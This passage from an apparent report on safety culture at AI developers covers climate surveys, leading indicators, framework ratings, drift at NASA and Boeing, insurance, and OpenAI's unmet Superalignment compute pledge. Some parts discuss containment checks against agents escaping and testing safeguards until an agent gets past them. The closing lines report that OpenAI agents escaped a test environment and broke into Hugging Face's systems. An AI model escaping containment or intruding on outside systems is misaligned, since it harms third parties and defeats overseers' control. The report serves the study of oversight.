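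Ladders are easy to understand, and managers can use the descriptions of higher steps for ideas about what to change. But a company can be on several steps at once. A developer might actively search for holes in its network security but deal with models that flatter users only after users complain, so a single grade would be wrong about both. Managers also tend to place their company higher than their staff do. A developer can ask each group separately to choose the description that fits, and then discuss why they chose differently.

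### Whether scores predict accidents

A climate score is much more useful if teams with better scores later have fewer accidents. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) combined earlier studies from many industries and found a correlation of −0.39 between a group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries, based on 421 groups. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship.) The correlation for individuals' own perceptions was weaker, at −0.14. The group correlation was slightly stronger, at −0.42, when the injuries came from medical or official records, which makes it less likely that the result arose because workers with a negative outlook remembered more injuries.

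Many studies of safety climate compared it with injuries that had already happened. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated the link between climate and later injuries from the link between injuries and later climate. A group's climate had a correlation of −0.24 with its later injuries, while injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with the group's later climate. The difference is small, and both directions are plausible. Workers who see a colleague get hurt may decide that the company cares less about safety than they thought. A low climate score can therefore result from past injuries as well as predict later ones.

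A correlation of −0.24 is modest. If a company ranked its teams by safety climate, roughly 58% of the top half would later have fewer injuries than the typical team, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship varied widely between studies, and there may be none in some workplaces.

Workers' perception of management's commitment to safety was the only part of safety climate that Beus and colleagues found to predict injuries dependably across settings. Its correlation with later injuries was −0.30. Groups that rated safety procedures or safety communication highly had slightly more injuries later, but each finding rests on only four results. If a developer's survey has room for only a few questions, most of them should be about what managers do when safety requires giving something up.

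Beus and colleagues found that a survey predicted injuries less well the longer researchers went on counting them afterwards, so a yearly survey may be too infrequent for a company that keeps reorganising. They also found that many questionnaires ask how dangerous the job is. Roofers will report more danger than accountants whatever their managers do, so these questions make climate look like a better predictor of injuries than it is. An AI developer could make the same mistake by asking staff how worried they are about AI, because the answers would mostly reflect opinions about the technology.

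There seems to be no comparable study of AI developers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.24, researchers would need about 130 teams. The largest developers have that many, but researchers would also need an outcome common enough to measure, such as skipped containment checks. They couldn't learn much by comparing whole companies, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. For now, the case for climate surveys at AI companies rests on evidence from jobs where workers who skip safety steps may get hurt themselves.

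### Leading indicators and counts of reports

A leading indicator is a measure that changes before accidents happen. At a refinery, it might be the number of overdue inspections of pressure-relief valves. An AI developer could track overdue safety actions, or how many evaluations finished too late for anyone to act on the results.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive advises companies to pair each leading indicator, which tracks whether a safeguard is in use, with a lagging one, which counts that safeguard's failures. For a containment check, the leading indicator could be the share of training runs that had the check, and the lagging one how often an agent escaped. If 99% of runs had the check and agents still escaped, the check is poor. If only half of the runs had it and the company recorded no escapes, it was probably lucky or failed to notice one.

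Counts of reports are harder to interpret, because a better culture can raise them, as Edmondson found with medication errors. If staff report 20 of the 100 near misses they come across in one quarter, and 40 of the 80 they come across in a quarter a year later, reports have doubled while near misses have fallen by a fifth.

A company can estimate its total number of near misses by comparing staff reports with what automatic monitors catch. Suppose staff report 20 near misses in the first quarter and the monitors catch 30, including 6 that staff also reported. The monitors caught 30% of the staff-reported cases, so if they caught the same share of all near misses, there were about 100. A year later, staff report 40 and the monitors again catch 30, with 15 caught by both, which gives an estimate of 80. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be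 too low if staff and monitors both notice mainly the obvious cases, which is likely, but the trend can still be informative.

ICAO expects staff in a mature culture to give their names in confidence when they report, because they trust the company to treat them fairly, so a falling share of anonymous reports can be a good sign. A very low number of reports deserves suspicion. Kirwan and colleagues surveyed Boeing's European research arm and found that accidents and incidents were rare, so the company was collecting little information about what might lead to one. The company then encouraged staff to report near misses.

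### How targets spoil a measure

Measures tend to become less accurate when someone's pay or reputation depends on them. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. It happens to injury counts when bonuses are tied to them, and it can happen to good measures of culture too.

If a developer tells 500 engineers to file two reports a month, it will get 1,000 reports a month, many of them trivial. Reading them at 15 minutes each will take 250 hours, and a report about a gap in containment may wait for weeks. A research head whose bonus depends on the climate survey can try to raise the score by telling the team about the bonus the day before the survey opens. Managers can also reduce the number of overdue safety actions by setting later deadlines or agreeing to fewer actions.

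Keeping the results out of pay decisions removes much of the temptation to distort them. In the factory trial described earlier, supervisors saw their own results in private and chose their own targets. The board still needs to see the results, and managers will want to look good to it, so an auditor should check a sample of the underlying records. The board should also respond to a bad score by asking what caused it. If the first manager to report a bad score loses a promotion over it, few others will report one.

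### The seven indicators in the EU Code

The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice, Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025), give seven examples in Measure 8.3 of what would indicate a healthy risk culture:

1. Leaders set the tone, for example by clearly explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
2. Staff can communicate clearly about decisions on serious risks and challenge them.
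3. Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risks are independent enough to do so without bias.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
5. Staff actively use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on the reports.
6. The company informs workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
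7. The company doesn't retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about serious risks that the person has reasonable grounds to believe.

These are examples, joined by "and/or", so a company could rely on some of them or propose others. The fourth and fifth are the most useful because they depend on what staff think and do, which a company can't achieve just by writing a policy. But the Code sets no minimum response rate or score. The invented company above could use its average score to report that its staff are comfortable raising concerns, without mentioning the evaluators. The AI Office could prevent this by asking for the results by team, the response rates and the questions.

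### Grading the published frameworks

Outsiders usually can't survey a company's staff, so they grade its documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* does this in unusual detail. For the December 2025 scoring, researchers, most of them at SaferAI, compared twelve developers' frameworks with 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment, and a firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores. The team published its reasons for each of the 780 scores, so readers can dispute individual ones.

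The median score for governance, which includes risk culture, was 20%, and scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer. The risk-culture scores mentioned earlier, with eight companies at 10% or lower, cover only the narrow sense of building risk awareness into daily work. NVIDIA scored highest on that measure, at 75%, for commitments that included regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. A developer that copied the best governance commitment on every criterion would score 75% for governance overall, so most of the low scores are not due to a lack of ideas.

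The scores are based on companies' documents rather than their behaviour. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. A framework can also score well for promising an outside audit even if the company then picks an incompetent auditor. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. The researchers disclose this, but readers may want to check G42's scores more carefully.

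Several companies have changed their frameworks since the scoring. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that was scored, from May 2025, with one that no longer promises to pause on its own. OpenAI has added its Frontier Governance Framework and decided to rewrite the older Preparedness Framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Meta with a more detailed framework and Google DeepMind with covering manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Google DeepMind had already received credit for covering manipulation in the December scoring, so some of these changes may not be new.

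Such changes are hard to interpret when a company doesn't explain them, since a shorter commitment could be a correction or a retreat. The EU Code should help a little, because Measure 1.3 requires signatories to record how and why they changed their framework and to give the AI Office the full text within five business days.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded nine companies on a wider range of evidence in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers assigned grades across 37 indicators, using policies, research, news reports and the companies' disclosures. The institute also sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine completed.

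The index has no separate grade for safety culture. The closest is governance and accountability, where Anthropic got the best grade, a B, and five of the nine companies got a D− or an F. The companies that appear in both ratings compare as follows:

| Company | Risk governance (December 2025 scoring) | Governance and accountability (July 2026 index) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | C |
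| Google DeepMind | 12% | C− |
| Meta | 15% | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | F |

Anthropic ranked first and OpenAI second in both ratings, but the order of the other three companies differed. xAI scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind and Meta for what it had written down, but came last of the five when reviewers could consider other evidence. The two ratings used different criteria at different times, so a gap between promises and conduct does not explain all of the difference.

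The institute's advice to companies addresses culture more directly than its grades do. The institute recommends that Meta strengthen its whistleblower protections and "align culture with policy". It recommends that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and set up an independent audit, and finds it unclear which body inside the company can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

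Neither rating includes a survey of employees. Investors and regulators can use the ratings to see what a company has promised and disclosed, but they would need access to its staff to learn whether an evaluator with a doubtful result feels able to report it.

### A small set of measures for an AI developer

A developer could begin with the seven measures proposed below. They are based on the evidence above and on practices described in earlier sections, but nobody has tested them together at an AI company.

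| Measure | Source | How often | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each team's view of whether managers put safety first, compared with its managers' view | Anonymous survey of about ten questions, run by a university | Every six months | People who distrust the company don't answer |
| What happened to the last safety concern a person had | Outside interviews with 20 staff chosen at random | Every quarter | People leave out what embarrasses them, and 20 is a small number |
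| Share of the near misses caught by monitors that staff also reported | Incident log and monitoring records | Every quarter | Staff and monitors both miss the same kinds of event |
| Time taken to answer reports, and the share that led to a change | Reporting system, with a sample checked by an auditor | Every month | Managers close reports without fixing anything |
| Overdue safety actions, weighted by the harm they are meant to prevent | List of actions, including every change of deadline | Every month | Managers agree to fewer actions |
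| Share of serious doubts about a launch that the decision-maker read in the original and answered | Launch records, read by internal audit | After every major launch | People stop writing their doubts down |
| Planted faults that reviewers caught, and the time taken to halt a real training run | Unannounced tests | Every quarter | Staff learn to recognise the tests |

The survey and interviews cover what staff believe, while the other measures cover what they did. Differences between the two are often the most useful result. If survey scores are high but staff report few of the near misses that the monitors catch, staff may be comfortable raising concerns in principle but too busy to do it, or they may not recognise a near miss. The interviews can help find out which.

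The first round mainly provides a baseline. Nobody knows what a good score is for an AI developer, so at first a company can only compare its teams with each other and with their own earlier results. It should keep the wording of the core questions the same in every round, even if someone thinks of a better version, because otherwise it won't know whether a change in scores came from the culture or the wording.

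Executives will probably ask for one overall score. A company that scored 90 out of 100 on six of these measures and 10 on the seventh would average 79. If the 10 were for halting a training run, the board would need to know immediately, but the average wouldn't show it.

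## Why safety cultures decay and what keeps them going

A company that repeats these measurements every six months will probably see some of them get worse, even if nobody has decided to care less about safety. Overdue safety actions pile up, reviewers read a little faster, and staff stop mentioning faults that have never hurt anyone. Safety researchers use the term "drift" for this gradual loosening of safety practice under pressure, in which each step seems reasonable.

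### Drifting toward a boundary nobody can see

Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes everyday work as movement within three boundaries: bankruptcy, an unbearable workload, and accidents. Managers demand efficiency to keep the company away from bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do things to avoid overload. Both pressures move the work toward accidents. People also vary their methods a little from day to day, and the variations that save time or money tend to become habits.

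People usually notice when they are close to bankruptcy or exhaustion, but they get much less warning of an accident. Hazardous work has several overlapping safeguards, so one can fail without any visible effect. Suppose an AI developer has three independent safeguards against an agent escaping, and each stops 90% of attempts. One attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. If each safeguard weakens until it stops only 70%, 27 attempts in 1,000 get through, even though the team responsible for each safeguard sees only a modest decline.

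The decline can also be too slow to notice. If staff shorten a two-hour containment check by 10% every quarter, the check will take 52 minutes after two years, although no single cut is longer than 12 minutes.

In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traced the accident to decisions about passenger numbers, timetables, berths and the crew's working patterns. People in different departments made these decisions at different times, each trying to save time or money, and none of them could see how little safety margin the others had left. Rasmussen thought that when work has drifted this far, preventing one mistake only means that a different one will cause the accident later.

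Safety campaigns can counter the drift toward unsafe practice, but only while they continue. A wider safety margin may not help, because people tend to use it up. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. An AI developer could do this by weakening its safeguards one at a time in a sealed test environment until an agent gets past them. Staff would then know roughly how far the safeguards can be weakened before they fail.

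A simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces this kind of drift. That shows the theory is consistent, but not how often real companies drift. The theory is also hard to test, because investigators usually learn where the boundary was only after somebody has crossed it.

### How faults come to seem normal

Rasmussen's model explains why practice moves. The people involved are often intelligent and careful and can see at least some of the change, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why they don't object. She draws on NASA's loss of two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. In what she calls the normalisation of deviance, people keep accepting a departure from the design until they no longer see it as one.

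Hot gas escaped past rubber seals in one of Challenger's booster rockets, and a piece of foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and damaged the wing. NASA had seen both problems on earlier flights, and the shuttle's design allowed for neither. Each time, engineers judged that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, and they took its safe return as evidence that they were right. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares this growing body of experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold larger and larger deviations.

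The warnings were also confusing because a flight with damage was often followed by several without any, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. The worst damage came in unusual conditions that seemed unlikely to recur, while minor damage happened so often that it looked normal. Newcomers sometimes objected, but went along once they learned the reasoning behind the earlier decisions. The whole agency knew about both problems, so nobody had to hide anything. Senior managers relied on the same engineering analyses that had already classed the faults as acceptable.

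The space shuttle's runs of safe flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. According to *Reflections on safety*, an article by a former spacecraft engineer who now works on AI standards, NASA managers before Challenger put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and failed on two, or 1 in 67.5. At that rate, there was a 70% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, the number flown before Challenger, and a 27% chance of 87 in a row, the number flown between the two accidents.

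### What NASA reformed and what came back

After Challenger, NASA spent 32 months redesigning the boosters and reorganising itself before it flew again. The table compares its reforms with what the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found 17 years later.

| Problem in 1986 | What NASA changed | What the board found in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff had little power | Created a safety office at headquarters, but without direct authority over safety staff elsewhere | Safety staff still depended on the programme they oversaw, and one person held three safety posts |
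| Warnings didn't reach the top | Moved shuttle management to headquarters and brought engineers and astronauts into the final launch review | Reviews still passed on earlier judgements, and details disappeared as reports moved up |
| Launch schedule too tight | Promised to treat the shuttle as experimental | Staff worked evenings and weekends to meet a deadline for the space station |
| Poor tracking of repeated faults | Built databases and analysed trends | NASA had no systematic way to spot trends |

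Budget cuts explain much of the relapse. The shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before the Columbia accident, and its workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. The White House and Congress set the budget, but NASA's leaders chose to keep all their programmes and look for savings. In 1994 the agency's head, Daniel Goldin, dismissed warnings that cuts would affect shuttle safety as "a bunch of crap".

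One of the reforms backfired. NASA began labeling faults "in-family" if they fell within its past experience, so that engineers could concentrate on unfamiliar ones. Foam strikes got this label and therefore less attention. After a large piece of foam hit a booster in October 2002, managers postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight.

Foam struck Columbia's wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers wanted military photographs of the damage, but managers cancelled the first request because it hadn't gone through the proper channels. They asked the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for pictures, which was hard to do without first seeing the damage. As with Challenger, managers put the burden of proof on the worried engineers.

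The case is good evidence that reforms can unravel, but the reason is less certain. Vaughan wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents, so the report does not independently confirm Vaughan's own account. Vaughan also points out that, looking back, we can't see any accidents the reforms prevented. Some of what looks like decay was there from the start, because NASA never gave its safety office the authority the Challenger investigators had recommended.

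### Boeing's managers and the rest of its staff

After the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Congress ordered an outside review of the company's safety culture. The FAA published the *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* in February 2024. After reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducting over 250 interviews, the panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and other staff on safety culture. Boeing's written procedures followed international standards, but they were complicated and kept changing, and many employees didn't understand their part in them.

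The panel also examined the Boeing employees whom the FAA authorises to check aircraft on its behalf. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect their independence, but managers could still punish them through their pay and furlough rankings. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations from around the time of the review. It alleged that a Boeing employee, trying to keep deliveries on schedule, had pressed one of these checkers to approve a 737 MAX that the checker thought did not meet the standards.

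In January 2024, shortly before the panel reported, the cover of an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing then changed its bonus plan so that, for 2024, safety and quality would determine 60% of the annual bonus score in the commercial aircraft division, where financial results had previously determined 75%. Most companies give safety a much smaller share than 60%. But Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) describes a move to a single incentive structure for the whole company from 2025, and the 2024 plan is hard to evaluate because it changed after a year.

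The evidence on results is mixed. Boeing said that in the first two months of 2024 employees filed over 500% more reports through its internal safety channel than a year earlier. The increase was encouraging, but it began before the company announced the new bonuses, so the accident and the publicity are likelier causes. In autumn 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume some of its own final aircraft checks and build more 737s each month, which suggests that the regulator saw improvement. Boeing also told shareholders that it had delivered 600 commercial aircraft in 2025, the most since 2018, but deliveries measure output, which can rise because a company makes fewer mistakes or because it catches fewer of them.

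In its annual report for 2025, Boeing said of its overall recovery that it had "not turned the corner just yet". Repeating the panel's interviews would provide the most useful evidence, by showing whether managers and staff now give similar answers.

### A change that lasted in Michigan

Doctors in intensive care often put a catheter into a large vein near the heart to give drugs and fluids. Bacteria can enter the blood this way and cause fatal infections. In 2004 hospitals in Michigan began a programme to prevent these infections, which Pronovost and colleagues describe in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (2006).

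The programme asked staff to wash their hands, cover the patient and themselves with sterile barriers, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove catheters as soon as the patient no longer needed them. Each unit had a doctor and a nurse in charge of the work, a checklist, and a cart with all the supplies. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. The units also worked on teamwork and safety culture, and they regularly received their own infection figures.

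In the 103 units that reported data, the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after about 18 months. (A catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day.) The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units reported no infections. A follow-up study by the same group in 2010 covered 90 of the units and found an average of 1.1 after three years. During this period, the units made the programme part of new staff induction and kept collecting infection data every month.

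It is harder to say how much of this was due to culture, because the programme had no comparison group and introduced the checklist, the equipment and the culture work together. *Matching Michigan* (Bion and colleagues, 2013) evaluated a similar programme that England later introduced in stages. Infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days in 20 months. But units still waiting to join improved too, and the decline did not speed up after staff were trained. Infections caught before patients reached intensive care also fell, which a programme inside intensive care could hardly have caused.

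English hospitals had already been through several national campaigns against infection, which may have caused most of the improvement there. Similar campaigns may also explain some of the improvement in Michigan. But in a 2011 study, Lipitz-Snyderman and colleagues found that deaths among older intensive-care patients fell somewhat more in Michigan than in nearby states, so the programme probably had some effect.

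Michigan is therefore strong evidence that hospitals can keep up safer practices for years, but weak evidence that changing the culture is the cause. Infections were also common enough to count every month, so a unit that was getting worse could find out quickly. AI developers don't have this advantage for their worst risks.

### Keeping a culture going at an AI developer

Fast growth makes a safety culture harder to sustain. Suppose a developer with 1,000 employees doubles in size every year while 15% of its staff leave. After two years it has 4,000 employees, and only about 720 of them, or 18%, were there at the start. Most employees would know about a serious incident from before the growth only secondhand, if at all, and many newcomers would learn the job from colleagues who had arrived a few months earlier.

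The accident boundary also moves. A containment check that was good enough for the last model may be too weak for the next one, so a developer can become less safe even if its staff change nothing. One remedy is for every exception to a safety rule to expire. If a team has permission to skip a test, that permission ends when work on the next model begins, and someone has to justify it again. The new request should state the original rule, so that managers compare the exception with that rule and not only with the previous exception.

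New staff can help spot drift because they haven't yet learned why everyone accepts a problem. A manager could ask each newcomer after a month what has surprised them, and write down the answer before anyone explains it away. As in Michigan, new staff should also learn safety practices in their first weeks, and they should hear about a few past incidents from people who were there. Managers should compare each new round of measurements with the first round as well as the previous one, since a small decline every six months is easy to excuse.

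Companies often lose good habits when the leader who kept them up leaves. If a research head always forwarded evaluators' notes unedited, the successor may not know that anyone relied on the unedited notes. Outgoing leaders should write down their unresolved doubts and informal practices for their successors. The board should also speak to departing safety leaders without the chief executive present.

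Safety budgets also need protection. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. An AI developer could similarly require a board vote before anyone moves computing power from safety work to a product. The protected amount has to grow with the company. If safety work gets 10 of a company's 100 units of computing power, and the total rises to 300 while the safety budget stays fixed, safety's share falls from 10% to about 3%.

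Drills matter most for tasks staff rarely do, such as halting a large training run. People who learn resuscitation lose much of the skill within months if they don't practise. At a company that doubles in size every year, a yearly drill would also leave many new employees waiting months for their first one, so a developer should probably hold one every quarter.

This upkeep takes time away from other work, so it too can gradually lapse. Kroll and colleagues note that organisations tend not to value maintenance or include it in their estimates of risk. Staff can go through a drill without thinking as easily as they can a checklist. A developer may do better to protect a few practices strictly than to have a long list that it gradually stops following.

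The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme takes this narrow approach. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, and it covers only what a submarine needs to keep water out and to recover from flooding. *Reflections on safety* reports that the Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified because of schedule pressure. Submarines have improved in other ways since 1963, so the programme is not the only reason for this record, but it has lasted through many changes of leadership. An AI developer could treat containment the same way and allow no exceptions to it.

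### Regulators and auditors

A regulator has no launch date to meet, so it can keep asking about safety after a company's interest has faded. But outside pressure doesn't always favour safety. At NASA, much of the pressure to do more with less came from the White House and Congress.

Regulators can also be too slow. Rasmussen wrote that US authorities typically needed six to ten years to produce detailed safety rules, so they came to rely more on a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. The EU's Code of Practice likewise leaves many details to the developer. This suits a technology that changes every few months, but a regulator can enforce a general duty only if it understands the work well enough to judge whether a company has met it.

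According to the National Academies, Japan's nuclear regulator had several weaknesses before the Fukushima disaster in 2011. It lacked independence from the industry, failed to act on credible warnings, had too few staff and too little technical competence, and was complacent. An AI regulator could easily have the same problems, since the companies it oversees can pay experts far more.

Outside auditors may know more about the technology, but they need access and influence. NASA's independent safety panel inspected only occasionally and depended on NASA's engineers to tell it what was serious. In 1985 the panel told the agency to stop treating the shuttle as an operational vehicle, but NASA continued to do so. The auditors that six AI companies are hiring under the White House Accord will face a similar difficulty if they can only give advice.

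After several years, auditors may also come to accept the company's habits for the same reasons its staff do. Vaughan suggests that organisations let sociologists or anthropologists study their culture continuously, and replace these researchers every year so that someone always sees the workplace as a newcomer would. Yearly replacement would be too frequent for technical auditors, who need time to learn the systems, but a developer could rotate part of the team.

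### Whether insurers could enforce minimum safeguards

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect a company, charge more for risky behaviour, or refuse cover until the company adopts safeguards. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines whether this could work for frontier AI. Trout's employer underwrites AI risks and would presumably benefit from more AI insurance, but it did not fund the research.

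Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's checks and conditions outweigh this effect. Trout thinks insurance is most likely to improve safety in the case of catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because customers and competition do little to prevent them and a company may be unable to pay for all the damage.

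Lower insurance premiums alone would probably not give an AI developer enough reason to reduce risk. Suppose a policy pays up to $2 billion and the insurer puts the chance of a full claim at 1% a year, so the expected cost is $20 million a year. A developer that halved the risk could save about $10 million a year in premiums, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would hardly notice. Refusing cover would be far more powerful than adjusting premiums if the law required developers to be insured, because the insurer could then keep a model off the market until the developer met its conditions.

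Trout does not expect suitable insurance to develop by itself and proposes a narrow legal requirement. A single specialised insurer would cover the few leading developers against catastrophic risks only. Ideally the developers would own it together, as a mutual, so that each had a reason to check on the others. The law would bar a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer of its own. The US nuclear industry has a similar arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, its operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, and their mutual insurer uses the institute's ratings in setting premiums.

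Critics of this kind of regulation point to insurers that underpriced policies to win customers, or that encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information. A single insurer would avoid the price competition, but the companies it was supposed to discipline would own it, and they might all prefer easy conditions. The insurer would also have little past data for estimating the risk. If its estimates of the yearly risk ranged from 0.1% to 5%, the expected cost of the policy above would range from $2 million to $100 million.

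The hardest problem for insurance is that a catastrophe could cause far more damage than insurers can cover. Like shareholders, they can lose only a limited amount, so they have no financial reason to care how far the damage exceeds it. Governments might also regulate less if they believe insurers are handling the risk. Insurance therefore looks more useful for enforcing basic safeguards, such as containment tests and working shutdown systems, than for deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to build.

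### What customers will pay for

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how customers affect safety. In it, one company supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a chatbot. When the chatbot makes a mistake, such as giving bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for extra safety training.

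In a simple case, mistakes cost an agency 100/x a year after x units of training, and each unit costs 1. The agency wants to minimise its total cost:

100/x + x

The total is lowest at x = 10. If the supplier has already provided the equivalent of 4 units, the agency adds 6; if the supplier has provided 12, it adds nothing. Agencies therefore do less when the supplier does more, but this never reduces the total.

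Competition among the agencies can increase their spending on safety, because an agency with fewer costly mistakes takes business from its rivals. With five agencies whose services are partial substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each wants about 53% more safety training than would maximise the whole industry's profits. But strong competition also reduces profits, and in some versions of the model it lowers total spending on safety.

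The supplier tends to invest too little because it receives only part of the gain that its work brings to every agency. If it charges a fixed subscription and captures half of the gain from each deal, and if its training transfers only partly to the agencies' own tasks, it may do about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. A legal minimum could increase that amount, although Tsoy warns that a very strict one might drive the supplier out of the market or lead firms not to use AI.

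Tsoy's model deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it, but it loses nothing if the same AI model helps a stranger attack a power grid. Most customers also can't tell whether a developer's engineers still run the full containment check. Governments, unlike most customers, also answer to the people such an attack would harm. A government department could require the results of recent shutdown drills before buying a model and again at each contract renewal.

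## How commitments held up at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023 to 2026

Customers and regulators can rarely watch an AI developer at work, but they can compare its promises with what it did later. OpenAI and Anthropic suit this comparison because both made specific promises about safety in 2023 and have since had to decide whether to keep them when doing so was expensive.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

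In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. OpenAI promised to devote to this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute means computing power.)

Six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to that (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It got far less, through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

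Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a later New Yorker report on the shortfall. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, and one researcher said most of this was on the oldest and worst chips. Researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

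Comparing 20% with 1% or 2% suggests a shortfall of 90% or more, but the percentages are shares of different totals. The pledge was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate it. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and meant 5 units a year. If its total then doubled to 200, those 5 units would be 2.5% of the new total. A team that got 1% or 2% would have received 2 to 4 units, which is 20% to 60% less than the pledge.

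Even on this generous reading OpenAI fell short, and its refusals of the team's requests for chips count against it more than the percentages do. Executives could decide what the pledge meant each time the team asked, and they repeatedly decided against the team. To be enforceable by the board, the pledge would have needed to state an amount for each quarter and name the executive responsible for delivering it.

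The promise was still useful to OpenAI. Leike told the New Yorker that the new team was "a pretty effective retention tool". The team also produced some research, including experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. But one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

### Leike's resignation

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote in public posts that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and his team had sometimes struggled to get the compute it needed. He asked his remaining colleagues to change the culture.

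OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other research groups. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They described an approach based mainly on testing the models OpenAI was developing, with less theoretical work on how to control much more powerful ones. That was a reasonable research strategy, but it differed from the one OpenAI had announced ten months earlier, and they did not explain what had happened to the 20%.

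Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took seriously the argument that safety researchers do better inside the wider research organisation than in a separate team, but accepted that critics had good reason for doubt. A commentary in Lawfare argued that, by OpenAI's own account, the company was closing a team it badly needed. OpenAI had repeatedly said that AI could soon threaten humanity, even if readers might doubt it.

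Kahn's sources disagree about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and staff forced the board to take Altman back. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, the team's access depended on Sutskever's standing, since he was the only member with enough influence to argue for it.

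Leike joined Anthropic soon after resigning, which is a reason for some caution about his later remarks on OpenAI. But his complaint about compute is well supported, because many other people described the same problem. An exchange that Tech Brew highlighted from the New Yorker's investigation is weaker evidence. When reporters asked to meet researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." This was one confused press officer's reply, and OpenAI still employed people who studied how to control its models.

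### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses

Superalignment was supposed to prepare for systems that did not exist yet. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had models that could do damage without being asked. During testing, a group of its agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computer systems.

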